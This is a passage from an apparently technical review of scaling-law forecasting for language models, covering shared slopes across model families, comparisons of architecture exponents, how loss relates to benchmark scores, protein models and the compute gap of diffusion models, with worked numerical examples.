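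Sharing slopes and skills also leaves far fewer values to estimate. With three skills, 12 benchmarks and 30 families, Sloth has 159 free values. A law with a separate offset for every family on every benchmark has 396, even if compute is its only input.

The formula treats model size and training data separately because models trained with equal compute can have different abilities. In Polo and colleagues' fit, reasoning depended mainly on model size, while knowledge depended strongly on both size and data. For a budget of 3.3 × 10²² operations, the formula's best model for reasoning has 31 billion parameters and 180 billion training tokens, while its best model for knowledge has 370 million parameters and 15 trillion tokens. Those token counts are the lowest and highest that the researchers allowed, so the direction of the difference is more believable than the exact numbers.

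### How Polo and colleagues tested Sloth

The data covered 30 families and 12 benchmarks from two versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. For each test, Polo and colleagues left out all of a family's models except the smallest, fitted the law, and predicted the scores of those they had left out. They treated a base model and its instruction-tuned version as separate families, and removed one from the fit when testing the other.

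The Sloth paper compares its method with four alternatives. The first is Owen's compute law, fitted to all model families together, and the second adds an offset for each family. The third predicts Ruan and colleagues' principal components from compute. The fourth uses model size and training tokens, as Sloth does, but treats each benchmark separately instead of assuming that benchmarks share a few common skills.

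Sloth's average error was similar to or lower than that of the version without common skills, and it often beat the other methods. Using a few shared skills therefore seems to lose little of the information that matters for prediction. Polo and colleagues also repeated the test with the two smallest models of each family in the fit, so that they could estimate a slope for the family under the rival laws, and got qualitatively similar results.

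This is good evidence that slopes carry over between well-known families of language models, but weaker evidence that they carry over to an unfamiliar developer's models. The test families included Llama 3, Qwen 2 and Yi 1.5, and the rules as described do not exclude Llama 2 from the fit when Llama 3 is the target. The test was also easier than a full leave-one-family-out test, because the fit always included the target family's smallest model. Polo and colleagues say their main limitation is that Sloth usually needs results from at least one model of the family.

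That model should also be of the same kind as the target. Instruction tuning greatly raised the skill that Polo and colleagues call instruction following, but had mixed effects on knowledge. An analyst who measured a base model and applied its offset to the chat version would probably underestimate how well the chat version follows instructions.

The shared slopes can be combined with Ruan and colleagues' idea of predicting new tasks. Polo and colleagues used Sloth to estimate the skills of Llama 3 70B as if it didn't exist yet, then predicted its programming score from those skills with what they call decent accuracy. When they tried the same with AgentBench, they had to drop the family offsets to avoid overfitting (fitting chance patterns in the data), because too few models had agent results to estimate a separate offset for each family.

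### What a wrong slope costs

Suppose the analyst's model took 10²² operations to train and scores 30% on a benchmark where guessing scores zero, and she borrows a slope of 1.2 logits per tenfold increase in compute from other families. The logit of 30% is −0.85. A version trained with 10²⁴ operations uses two tenfold increases in compute, so its predicted logit is −0.85 + 2 × 1.2 = 1.55, a score of 83%. The table shows the score if the family's true slope is lower or higher.

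| Slope (logits per tenfold compute) | 10²² operations | 10²³ operations | 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 30% | 49% | 68% |
| 1.2 (borrowed) | 30% | 59% | 83% |
| 1.6 | 30% | 68% | 91% |

The forecast at 10²³ operations is off by 9 or 10 points in either direction. At 10²⁴, it is 15 points too high if the true slope is 0.8 and 9 points too low if it is 1.6. These two errors are equal in logits, but the second is smaller in percentage points because scores flatten near 100%. An uncertainty range around the 83% forecast would therefore extend further down than up.

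An error in the offset affects the forecast less here. If the small model scored low by chance and its typical score is really 34%, the forecast at 10²⁴ operations rises only from 83% to 85%.

If the developer had also released a model with 10²¹ operations, she might prefer to estimate the slope from the family itself. Whether this helps depends on how noisy the scores are. Suppose each score has a random error of about 0.2 logits, roughly what a 100-question test gives at a score of 30%. Extending a line through the two small models by two factors of ten multiplies the larger model's error by 3 and the smaller one's by −2, so the forecast's typical error is 0.2 × √(3² + 2²), or 0.72 logits. With a borrowed slope, the typical error is √(0.2² + (2d)²), where d is how far family slopes typically lie from the borrowed one. Borrowing is therefore better than measuring only if d is less than about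 0.35. Partial pooling avoids this choice by using a weighted compromise between the family's own data and the average of all families.

Real families can differ by about this much. In Ruan and colleagues' data, Llama 2's MMLU score rose from 43.8% to 69.8% with ten times the compute, a slope of about 1.5 logits after correcting for guessing. Qwen1.5's score rose from 62.0% with 7 billion parameters to 77.2% with 72 billion, a slope of just under 1.0. Using Qwen1.5's slope to predict Llama 2 70B's score from Llama 2 7B's gives 60%, which is 10 points too low. Using Llama 2's slope to predict Qwen1.5 72B's score from Qwen1.5 7B's gives 84%, which is 7 points too high.

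Part of this gap comes from using compute as the only input. Alibaba trained the larger Qwen model on 3 trillion tokens and the smaller one on 4 trillion, whereas both Llama 2 models had 2 trillion. A scaling law with separate terms for model size and data can account for this. An analyst would also use the average slope of many families rather than the slope of one, which should make such large errors less common.

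The starting score also has to be well above the guessing level. On a four-option test, 30% is only 5 points better than chance. With the same slope of 1.2 and a correction for guessing, a small model that scores 30% leads to a forecast of 58% two factors of ten later. If it had scored 28%, the forecast would be 49%. A two-point difference in the seed score, which could easily be luck, changes the forecast by nine points. The analyst should choose seed benchmarks on which her model is clearly better than guessing and clearly short of perfect.

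### Borrowed constants in laws for loss

Choshen and colleagues tested the same idea on loss when they borrowed the two size constants, A and α, from earlier work. They estimated a family's other constants from the saved stages, or checkpoints, of its smaller training runs. In the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

N doesn't change during a training run, so the checkpoints of a single run show how the loss falls as D grows but reveal only the sum of E and A/N^α. They can't show how much of that sum would disappear in a larger model.

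Suppose the sum is 2.20 for a model with a billion parameters and α is 0.3. If the size term contributes 0.50 to that sum, the sum for a model seven times larger would be 1.98. If it contributes 0.70, the larger model's sum would be 1.89. These predictions differ by almost 5%, but the checkpoints of the small run fit both cases equally well, so the choice between them depends on the borrowed values of A and α.

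Choshen and colleagues used the borrowed values to predict the loss of the 7-billion-parameter model in OLMo, a family of openly documented models from the Allen Institute for AI. They predicted it from checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter models with an error below 1%. Their error is usually at least about 4%, so luck may have helped.

The approach failed on T5-Pile and also did badly on the largest OPT model, OPT-175B. Predictions from models with 8.7, 13 and 30 billion parameters missed by 37%, 25% and 15% respectively. The error shrank as the starting model got closer in size to the target, as expected if the borrowed size constants were wrong for OPT. But the size gap can't fully explain the error. OPT-175B is about six times larger than the 30-billion-parameter model, a smaller gap than the sevenfold one for OLMo, yet the error was at least 15 times larger than OLMo's.

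OPT is an ordinary decoder-only transformer, like most of the models in Choshen and colleagues' collection, so an analyst who looked only at its architecture would have had no reason to expect worse results than for OLMo. Whether an error of 15% matters depends on the decision. Choshen and colleagues note that published experiments on training choices usually report differences in loss of 4% to 50%, so a law with an error of up to 20% can still separate many of the options. An error of 37% would hide most of the differences between those options.

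The fitted constants vary together to some extent across families. Three principal components accounted for 99.49% of the variation in the five constants across the collection, and the logarithm of A rose with α in a nearly straight line. If the line were exact, the size terms of all families would be equal at one model size and spread out on either side of it. The height of a family's curve could then be calculated from how fast the family improves.

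At least part of the link between A and α could arise from the fitting, even if the recipes had nothing deeper in common. A is the value of the size term for a model with a single parameter, which is far below any size in the data. When two families have similar losses at a billion parameters, the one with the steeper line must have the higher value at one parameter. T5-Pile did not follow the pattern. Four other families had a different relation between B and β, and all of them had trained on the same text more than once.

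This method needs losses from checkpoints, which an analyst is unlikely to get from a developer that publishes no evaluations. The developer itself could train the larger model for up to 30% of the planned run and extrapolate from there, which avoids borrowing the size constants. Or it could train several small models. Choshen and colleagues consider five a safe number, because a single unusual run can distort the fit.

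### Treating a family's efficiency as a random draw

Sloth produces one number for each forecast, with no indication of how far off it might be. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, keep Sloth's shared slopes but treat the family offsets, which are each family's efficiencies at the different skills, as random draws from a bell curve centred on zero. The shape of the curve, estimated from all families, shows how much they differ and whether efficiencies for different skills are correlated.

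The individual scores are also random, each drawn from a beta distribution, which is confined to values between 0 and 1. If the formula gives an average score μ on benchmark j, the variance is μ(1 − μ)/(1 + φ_j), where φ_j is larger for benchmarks with less noise. With φ_j = 50, for example, the standard deviation is about 7 points when the average is 50% and about 4 points when it is 90%.

To predict the score of a model that nobody has evaluated, the software draws a set of plausible values for the shared constants and a plausible efficiency for the family, given any results from the family's other models. It then draws a score from the beta distribution. It repeats these steps many times and uses, for example, the middle 90% of the simulated scores as a prediction interval. The interval therefore accounts for uncertainty about the slopes and the family's efficiency, as well as the noise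 in a single score.

Cai and colleagues fitted the model to 285 language models from 170 families, counting fine-tuned versions as separate families because the effects of fine-tuning are hard to predict. The version with four skills, each tied to one benchmark, did best on their selection criterion. The skills were mathematics, instruction following, common sense and the logical puzzles of BIG-Bench Hard. Across families, efficiency on the puzzles correlated above 0.5 with efficiency in both mathematics and common sense. If a new developer's model is unusually good at logic puzzles for its size, an analyst could therefore raise her forecast for its mathematics, though by only part of its advantage on the puzzles.

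The average family in this data has 1.7 models, and only families with several models of different scale give direct evidence about slopes. Many scores are also missing, because the data come from two versions of the leaderboard with six benchmarks each, and only 98 of the 285 models appear in both. Cai and colleagues assume that, once a model's abilities are taken into account, its missing scores are missing for unrelated reasons. They acknowledge that the overlap between the two versions doesn't rule out bias if this assumption is false.

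The intervals also depend on the new family plausibly coming from the same bell curve as the known ones. Cai and colleagues describe their families as a working grouping rather than a random sample of all possible families. Their formulas give an interval even for a family with no results, based on how much the known families vary. That interval should be wide, which is reasonable for another transformer from an unfamiliar company. It could still be too narrow for a model whose architecture changes the slope, because the framework allows only the offsets to differ between families.

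## The view that each class must be measured on its own

A slope estimated on other model classes gives a good forecast for a new class only if the new class improves with scale at about the same rate. People who think each class needs its own measurements see no reason to assume this. They can point to architectures that gained less than others from extra compute, to tasks where scores did not follow the loss, and to protein models that kept getting better at predicting sequences but barely improved at predicting which proteins work. Much of this evidence, though not all, is weaker than it first looks.

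### Ten architectures and one training recipe

The best-known experiment is from *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), in which Tay, Dehghani and colleagues trained ten kinds of language model at up to five main sizes each. They trained over 100 models in all, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters. Every model was trained for 2¹⁹ (about 524,000) steps on the same web text, with the same tokenizer, optimizer and learning-rate schedule. They then fine-tuned each one for 100,000 steps on a mixture of the language-understanding test sets GLUE, SuperGLUE and SQuAD.

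Some of the architectures stay close to the standard transformer. An automated search produced the layout of the Evolved Transformer, and the Switch Transformer uses only part of its network for each token. Others change how tokens exchange information. Performer approximates attention so that long texts take less compute, Funnel Transformer shortens the sequence as it moves through the layers, lightweight convolutions combine each token only with its neighbours, and MLP-Mixer replaces attention with a simpler learned mixing of positions. ALBERT reuses one set of weights in every layer.

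For each architecture, Tay and colleagues fitted a straight line to the loss against the logarithm of compute. A slope of 0.54 means that ten times as much compute lowered the loss by about 0.54. They also fitted a line to each architecture's accuracy after fine-tuning, and those accuracy slopes can be compared with each other but not with the loss slopes.

| Architecture | Slope for pretraining loss | Slope for accuracy after fine-tuning |
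|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| Funnel Transformer | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Evolved Transformer | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Lightweight convolutions | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| MLP-Mixer | 0.32 | −0.03 |
| Performer | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Switch Transformer | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| ALBERT | 0.08 | −0.12 |

The standard transformer improved most with scale on both measures, although it wasn't always the best model at a given size. The Funnel and Evolved Transformers had fairly similar slopes. Lightweight convolutions, MLP-Mixer and Performer, which replace or approximate attention, had much lower slopes. The Switch Transformer and ALBERT also had much lower slopes even though they keep ordinary attention, so changing attention can't be the only cause of a low slope.

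Some rankings reversed as the models grew. On SuperGLUE, the smallest Evolved Transformer scored 57.1 and the smallest standard transformer scored 56.9. The Evolved Transformer also led at the next size, 66.2 to 65.3, but trailed at the third, 70.5 to 74.0, and at the largest, 78.3 to 81.5. The early leads are small enough to be luck, but a forecaster who had seen only the two smaller sizes would have had no warning that the Evolved Transformer would fall more than three points behind.

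Three of the models also reached the same pretraining loss, 1.61, on the same text with the same tokenizer, but their test scores were very different.

| Model | Pretraining loss | GLUE | SuperGLUE | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer, Large | 1.61 | 86.4 | 78.3 | 88.6 |
| Funnel Transformer, XL | 1.61 | 79.8 | 68.0 | 83.7 |
| MLP-Mixer, XL | 1.61 | 57.3 | 58.9 | 65.7 |

MLP-Mixer's GLUE score even fell as the model grew, from 65.4 for the small version to 57.3 for the XL one, while its loss improved from 2.15 to 1.61. Tay and colleagues suggest that convolutional models fail in similar ways because many SuperGLUE tasks require comparing two parts of the input, such as a passage and a question, which is hard without attention. This weakness has little effect on the loss, presumably because few words in ordinary web text depend on such comparisons.

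The exact slopes are less reliable than the general pattern. The shared recipe closely followed the one for T5, a standard transformer, so it may have favoured standard transformers. An architecture that needs a different learning rate would look worse than it is, and if the mismatch grows with size, its measured slope would be too low. All models also had the same number of training steps, so the large ones were trained on no more data than the small ones.

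The slopes also depend on which models the fit includes. A straight line through the four Performer models in the paper's main results has a slope of about 0.49, nearly twice the published 0.25, while the same calculation for the standard transformer gives the published 0.54. Performer did level off early, and a single slope describes a flattening curve poorly. Its loss fell by only 0.07 from the base size to the large size, compared with 0.14 for the standard transformer.

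### Later measurements of exponents

Researchers have since compared architectures with more careful tuning. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained a modern transformer, a transformer with older components and an LSTM, the type of recurrent network that transformers replaced in language modelling. They chose learning rates separately for each architecture and subtracted an estimated floor of 1.9 from the loss, which corresponds to E in the scaling laws above. What remained followed

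L − E = A × C^(−γ),

where C is training compute and γ is the exponent. They found γ = 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the older-style transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Several years of improvements to the transformer had therefore barely changed the exponent, but the move from LSTMs to transformers had changed it a lot.

The compute multiple between two architectures stays constant if their exponents are equal and grows if they differ. To reach a loss 3.4 above the floor, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer. To reach 2.5 above the floor, it needed 29 times as much. Setting the two laws equal shows how fast the gap widens:

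C_transformer = k × C_LSTM^(0.067/0.093),

where k is a constant. The power is about 0.72, so giving an LSTM 100 times more compute is worth only as much as giving a transformer about 28 times more.

This can seriously mislead an analyst who borrows a slope. In the earlier example, a borrowed slope and a small model's score of 30% gave a forecast of 83% at 100 times the compute. If the small model were an LSTM and the slope came from transformers, the forecast should have been about 71%, assuming that equal losses mean equal scores.

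Gundlach and colleagues' models were very small, between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and forecasts far beyond that range are sensitive to the fitted exponents. The researchers used their exponents to estimate that language-model training became 3,360 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, at 2023 compute levels. When they changed the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by a quarter in either direction, keeping the curve fixed at 10¹⁶ operations, the estimate ranged from 485 to 35,860.

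Better tuning might also change the LSTM's exponent. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to transformers with 4 million to 34 million parameters, much the same range. They could not fit a reliable law with only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size. With 64 the law was imprecise, and it became accurate only with 256. Small models are harder to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

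Gundlach and colleagues tried eight learning rates at each of 11 sizes and kept most other settings fixed. Their transformer exponent is consistent with the values of 0.092 to 0.106 found in an earlier study. They found very little published work on how LSTMs scale, so the LSTM exponent has no similar check.

There is also evidence that changes to a transformer can alter the scaling exponent. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) tuned each architecture separately and compared it with a standard transformer. One variant rescales the signal between blocks of layers and adds back an earlier block's output. The standard transformer needed 1.12 times as much compute to match this variant at 10¹⁸ operations, and 1.25 times as much at 10²⁰. For another variant, which also adds layers partway through training, the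 ratio rose from 1.30 to 1.55 over the same range.

To test whether the trend would continue, the researchers trained a 7.4-billion-parameter model of the second kind, using eight times as much compute as the largest run in their fit. Its loss was 0.03 lower than the law predicted. They project a 2.7-fold advantage at 10²⁵ operations, though that is several thousand times more compute than this run used.

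When Chen and colleagues also reused the standard transformer's settings for the first variant, the improvement in the exponent disappeared. This makes Tay and colleagues' design look more doubtful, because their shared settings could have hidden good exponents as well as produced bad ones. The low slope they reported for the Switch Transformer now looks especially doubtful. They warned that they had scaled the largest Switch model poorly, and Chen and colleagues cite later scaling laws in which the advantage of such partly active models over ordinary transformers grows with compute.

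Some researchers still expect exponents to be the same for all current language models. In the position paper *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue that general features of transformers fix the exponents. These features include the softmax function, which turns a network's outputs into probabilities, and the averaging of many layers. Details of the data and architecture would then affect only the coefficients, which forecasters count as part of the offset. If they are right, a forecaster can safely use one transformer's slope for another, but their argument doesn't cover classes without these features.

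*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an earlier historical analysis, fitted several models of progress to the published record and also concluded that improvements in the exponents had contributed very little. This may not contradict the LSTM result, because newer architectures also tended to get more compute. In historical data, a steeper slope is therefore hard to tell apart from an offset that improved year by year.

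Tay and colleagues' main claim has therefore held up better than their ranking. Exponents can differ, and the difference between LSTMs and transformers appears to be large. The differences between transformer variants seem too small to matter much over the distances most forecasts cover. In the 83% example, raising the compute advantage from 1.30 to 1.55 would change the answer by only about one point.

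### When scores do not follow the loss

A forecaster who predicts the loss correctly still has to convert it into a score. One common formula is

score = a × e^(cL) + b,

where L is the loss on some fixed text and a, b and c are fitted constants. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, looked again at 46 tasks from a study by Samir Gadre and colleagues, who had trained transformers of different sizes on several collections of web text. A formula of this kind fitted closely on only 18 of the tasks, or 39%.

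The other 28 tasks did not scale predictably. On some, models with lower loss did worse, which researchers call inverse scaling. On others, scores changed direction partway, scattered widely around a trend, or showed no trend at all. On the rest, scores stayed low for a long time and then rose steeply, a pattern Lourie and colleagues call breakthrough scaling.

Part of the reason is that accuracy discards a lot of information. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 10% to the right answer to a question and 30% to the most likely wrong answer. A better model assigns 20% to the right answer and still 30% to the wrong one. Its loss on the right answer is much lower, but it still gets the question wrong. If the next model ranks the right answer first on many such questions at once, accuracy jumps.

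Seemingly minor choices also changed the trends. On HellaSwag, models trained on two different web collections followed the same curve when Lourie and colleagues measured the loss on ordinary web text. When they measured it on computer code instead, one collection looked much better than the other. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, the same change reversed which collection looked better.

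They also compared Gadre and colleagues' results with those of another group that had used ten of the same tasks. On CommonsenseQA, the scores in one study rose and fell while those in the other followed a clean trend, but the two studies used different numbers of answer options and different model designs. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study because the models were too similar in loss for a trend to be visible.

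The 39% comes from 46 tasks that are not a random sample of the skills people care about, so it is not the chance that a forecast will work on the analyst's own benchmarks. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that the two projects they drew on could share undetected biases. They also say that their result describes current practice and that better measurement methods might overcome some of the problems.

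The count also uses a strict definition of "predictable". A breakthrough task can still follow a smooth S-curve, as the supposedly sudden abilities studied by Ruan and colleagues did. But fitting an S-curve requires some models on its steep part. If every measured model still scores at chance, changing the formula can't show where scores will start to rise.

A more direct reply is to predict something other than accuracy. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared the loss on general text with the loss on the correct answers to test questions, using more than 6,000 checkpoints. They fitted

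L_test = K × (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test,

where the two E terms are the lowest losses the models could reach and K and κ are fitted constants. The formula generally described the relationship well. It worked even on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions on which one of the models never did better than chance.

Changing the training data substantially shifted this relationship between loss and capability, while changing the tokenizer had a minor effect and switching from a transformer to a state-space model had very little effect. So two models with the same training data and the same loss should do about equally well on these tests, even if their architectures differ. In their 2026 work on small models, Lourie and colleagues repeat the 39% figure but still rely on this relationship.

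This is hard to reconcile with Tay and colleagues' experiment, in which three models that also shared their training data all had a loss of 1.61 and had GLUE scores ranging from 57.3 to 86.4. However, the experiments differ. Tay and colleagues fine-tuned their models and measured accuracy, and the Funnel Transformer and MLP-Mixer changed only the part of the network that reads the input. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested models that continue a text, without fine-tuning, and mostly measured loss. Their result probably holds for mainstream architectures used in the ordinary way, but not for every design that reaches a good loss.

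The importance of training data makes the analyst's job harder. An unfamiliar developer usually reveals a model's architecture, because nobody could run the model otherwise, but may say almost nothing about its training data. If that data determines what a model can do at a given loss, the analyst can't be confident that her model resembles the well-measured ones just because it is an ordinary transformer.

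### Protein models

Protein language models are a harder test for borrowing because their data has nothing to do with text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 common kinds, and biologists write it as a string of letters. A model can learn to predict the next letter just as a language model predicts the next token, so it can use the same architecture.

To learn how mutations affect a protein's function, biologists make many variants of the protein and measure how well each one works, which they call its fitness. A model that has never been given these measurements then assigns a probability to each variant's sequence, and researchers check whether variants with a higher probability also have higher fitness. They report a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

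Hesslow, Zanichelli and colleagues (2022), in *RITA*, trained four transformers of different sizes, the largest with 1.2 billion parameters, on 150 billion amino acids each. They averaged the fitness correlation over 87 sets of laboratory measurements and tested how often a simple classifier could identify an enzyme's function from the model's internal representation.

| RITA model | Perplexity | Fitness correlation | Enzyme function correct |
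|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10.07 | 0.330 | 87.8% |
| Medium | 7.47 | 0.370 | 89.5% |
| Large | 6.18 | 0.381 | 90.8% |
| XLarge | 5.48 | 0.387 | 91.6% |

Everything improved with size, and Hesslow and colleagues presented the results as a benefit of scale, but the gains in fitness prediction had already slowed. From Small to Medium, the loss (converted from perplexity) fell by 0.30 and the fitness correlation rose by 0.040. From Medium to XLarge, the loss fell by another 0.31, but the correlation rose by only 0.017. At 1.2 billion parameters, RITA's correlation was still well below the 0.448 achieved by EVE, a specialised method that compares a protein with its evolutionary relatives.

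*ProGen2* (Nijkamp, Ruffolo and colleagues, 2022) tested larger models, up to 6.4 billion parameters, and measured their perplexity on two sets of proteins kept out of training. Scale helped much more on the set whose proteins could closely resemble known ones. Perplexity there fell from 12.9 for the 151-million-parameter model to 9.9 for the largest, or 23%. On less familiar proteins it fell from 15.0 to 13.9, or 7%, and did not improve at all between 764 million and 2.7 billion parameters.

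Even the training settings did not carry over well to protein models. When Nijkamp and colleagues started with standard settings from GPT-3, an early large language model, the loss drifted away from the expected power law. They had to lower the learning rate and adjust other settings before training became stable. An outsider who extrapolated from those first runs would have measured the effects of poor settings rather than the potential of protein models.

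### How loss can fall while fitness prediction stalls

A plausible explanation is that the model learns which sequences are common, and a sequence can be common for reasons unrelated to how well the protein works. One can write the probability of a sequence x roughly as

log p(x) = f(x) + h(x),

where f depends on the protein's fitness and h on everything else, such as which species biologists have sequenced most often. A better estimate of either part lowers the loss. Only a better estimate of f improves the ranking of variants by fitness.

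Suppose variant A works better than variant B, and f is 1 higher for A. A small model that has learned f but nothing about h ranks them correctly. A larger model also learns that B resembles proteins from a heavily studied group of bacteria, and adds 2 to B's value. This lowers its loss because such sequences are more common in the database, but the larger model ranks B above A.

Protein databases give a model many chances to learn such things. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson, 2025) lists repeated sequences and over-represented protein families among the main problems with biological data. Hesslow and colleagues chose not to group similar sequences before training RITA, so that the models would see everything in the database. That choice may have improved the loss more than it improved fitness prediction, but they did not run the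 comparison that would show this.

Spinner and colleagues tested how the amount of training data affects a protein model's predictions. They compared predictions from 14 versions of AMPLIFY, a model with 120 million parameters, with 213 sets of laboratory measurements. Each version was trained on the same database as it stood in a different year from 2011 to 2024. The average correlation rose and fell over the years, peaking at 0.38. It dropped between 2018 and 2021, although the database gained about a billion sequences.

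Spinner and colleagues conclude that protein models have not run out of useful data. Performance improved overall, if unevenly, and still depended on which sequences entered the database. They did only one training run for each year, so some of the ups and downs could be chance. They also kept model size fixed, so the study can't confirm or rule out the slowdown with size in the RITA results.

Individual proteins also differed widely from the average. For β-lactamase, an enzyme that makes bacteria resistant to some antibiotics, the correlation rose from about 0.25 to more than 0.6 as the database grew. Proteins with many known relatives tended to benefit from newer data, while those with few showed weak or declining trends. Laboratory measurements helped much more than additional sequences. A simple predictor trained on 10% of the measurements for each protein reached an average correlation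 of 0.52, and training on 80% raised it to about 0.675. The measurements were split at random, which made prediction easier because the same position in a protein could appear in both the training and the test data.

Protein models improve in some of the same ways as language models. Their loss falls with scale along a roughly similar curve, and enzyme classification kept improving with size across all four RITA models. But forecasters can't assume that the relationship between loss and usefulness also carries over. For fitness prediction, that relationship seems to depend on biology and on how people collect sequences, and studying chatbots can't teach a forecaster about either.

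### Comparing exponents across kinds of data

Hesslow and colleagues report an exponent of 0.74 for the protein loss, which they call much steeper than the roughly 0.5 for language. Both numbers are puzzling if taken literally. If loss were proportional to C^(−0.74), ten times more compute would cut it by 82%. The RITA models differ in size by a factor of roughly ten and were trained on equal amounts of data, yet the loss fell by only 26% from the smallest to the largest.

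The language figure is also about ten times too high. A survey in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports exponents of 0.048 to 0.052 from several language-model studies. One guess is that both of Hesslow and colleagues' figures have the decimal point one place too far to the right. If so, the values would be 0.074 for proteins and 0.05 for language, and proteins would still have the steeper curve.

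Exponents are hard to compare even when the printed values are right, because they depend on whether the researchers subtracted a floor from the loss. Gundlach and colleagues' law for the modern transformer, which has an exponent of 0.093 and a floor of 1.9, gives a loss of about 4.70 at 10¹⁶ operations and 3.73 at 10¹⁸. A power law fitted to the same two points without a floor has an exponent of about 0.05, which matches the surveyed values. So 0.093 and 0.05 can describe the same models over the same range.

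The two versions give different losses when extrapolated. At 10²² operations, the law with a floor gives a loss of about 2.68, and the law without one gives about 2.34. The floor reflects how unpredictable the data is, so it differs between kinds of data. There is no reason to expect protein sequences and English sentences to be equally unpredictable, and Hesslow and colleagues noted that their protein losses deviated from a power law more than language losses usually do.

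Differences in text collections and tokenizers also make the exponents harder to compare. Gundlach and colleagues point out that one influential language study found an exponent of 0.154 with another tokenizer and other data. Language studies therefore differ from one another about as much as any difference between language and proteins that one could hope to measure this way. A fair comparison would need the same fitting method for both kinds of data, with an estimated floor for each.

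### The cost of measuring every class

If the exponent must be measured separately for each class, nobody can forecast a class's capabilities before measuring models in it. The analyst can still test her company's model and report the results, but she can't estimate an exponent from one model. She therefore has no forecast for the announced larger version, whereas the shared-slope view gave her an uncertain one.

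Chen and colleagues' prediction for their 7.4-billion-parameter model shows that good measurements within a class can work well, but they take a lot of work. Chen and colleagues tuned the training settings for every architecture, found the best ratio of data to model size at five compute budgets, and fitted a separate rule for the learning rate. If each small size really requires testing 256 combinations of settings, even a 4-million-parameter model, which trains in under an hour on one graphics processor, could take up to 256 processor-hours. A developer can do this, but an outside analyst usually lacks the training data and code, even with enough money.

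There is also no obvious point at which to stop dividing models into classes. Architecture, training data, fine-tuning and test format each changed a trend in at least one of these experiments. If every such difference creates a new class, each model is in a class of its own and no earlier result applies to it. To be workable, this view has to specify which differences matter. The best candidates are replacing attention and moving to another kind of data. An unknown mix of training text is a more awkward candidate, because most of the models the analyst will have to judge were trained on one.

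## Diffusion and state-space language models as test cases

Diffusion and state-space models are a fairer test of borrowing than protein models, because they learn from the same text as ordinary language models and can take the same benchmarks. (An ordinary model here means a transformer that predicts the next token.)

A class can differ from ordinary models in how well it performs at a given amount of compute, how fast it improves, or which tasks it does well at a given loss. If only the level of performance differs, an analyst can use the slope measured on ordinary models and correct for the class with one measured model. If the rate of improvement also differs, that correction becomes less accurate as the models grow. If the mix of abilities differs, the analyst can predict the loss perfectly and still be badly wrong about particular tasks.

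### How a diffusion model generates text

*Scaling up Masked Diffusion Models on Text* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes masked diffusion, the most common kind of diffusion language model. For each training text, the software picks a masking rate between 0 and 1 at random and hides each token with that probability. The network then predicts the hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides.

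To generate text, the model starts from a row of masks. It predicts every position, keeps some of the predictions, and repeats the process until no masks remain. When it moves from a masking rate t to a lower rate s, it reveals each remaining token with probability (t − s)/t. With four equal steps, it reveals about 25 tokens of a 100-token answer per step, so it needs four passes through the network, whereas an ordinary model needs 100. However, the model can't base its prediction of one token on the others it reveals in the same step.

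A masked diffusion model never changes a token after revealing it. Uniform diffusion replaces tokens with random ones during training instead of masking them, so the model can revise its earlier choices but must also work out which tokens are wrong. Block diffusion generates blocks of tokens from left to right and uses diffusion only within each block.

### Why the losses are hard to compare

An ordinary language model predicts the tokens of a text in one order, so the sum of −log(p) for each token, given the tokens before it, is exactly −log of the probability of the whole text. A diffusion model could reveal the tokens in many orders. Its usual loss is the average over all of them, which is only an upper bound on −log of the text's probability.

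Suppose a diffusion model gives a two-token text a probability of 0.4 if it reveals the second token first, and 0.1 if it reveals the first token first. The two losses, 0.92 and 2.30, average 1.61. This average is too high even if the model uses each order half the time, because it would then produce the text with probability 0.25, a loss of 1.39. If it always reveals the second token first, its true loss is 0.92.

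In practice, diffusion models usually reveal the token with the most confident prediction first, rather than choosing the order at random. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, therefore scored texts in that order, which gives an exact probability for the model as people use it. For their best masked diffusion model at 10²⁰ operations, the loss was 2.84 with the usual bound and 2.78 with the exact method. For a few models far from the best size, the exact loss was slightly higher than the bound, presumably because the most confident order was a poor one for those texts.

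### From a loss gap to a compute multiple

A difference of 0.06 looks too small to matter, but an invented example shows why it does. Suppose that loss falls as C^(−0.05) for both classes and that, at equal compute, the diffusion model's loss is 15% higher. To catch up, it needs k times as much compute, where

k = 1.15^(1/0.05) = 1.15²⁰ ≈ 16.

With an exponent of 0.06, the same 15% gap would mean a compute multiple of about 10, and with 0.04 it would mean about 33. Small errors in the loss also change the multiple substantially. With an exponent of 0.05, a 14% gap gives a multiple of 14 and a 16% gap gives 19. Two teams can therefore measure nearly the same losses and publish quite different multiples.

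### Estimates of the diffusion gap

Nie and colleagues concluded that masked diffusion models need about 16 times as much compute as ordinary models to reach the same loss, and that this gap is constant. Their figure is the one usually quoted. They trained matched diffusion and ordinary models of several sizes at compute budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations, found the lowest loss at each budget, and fitted a power law through those points.

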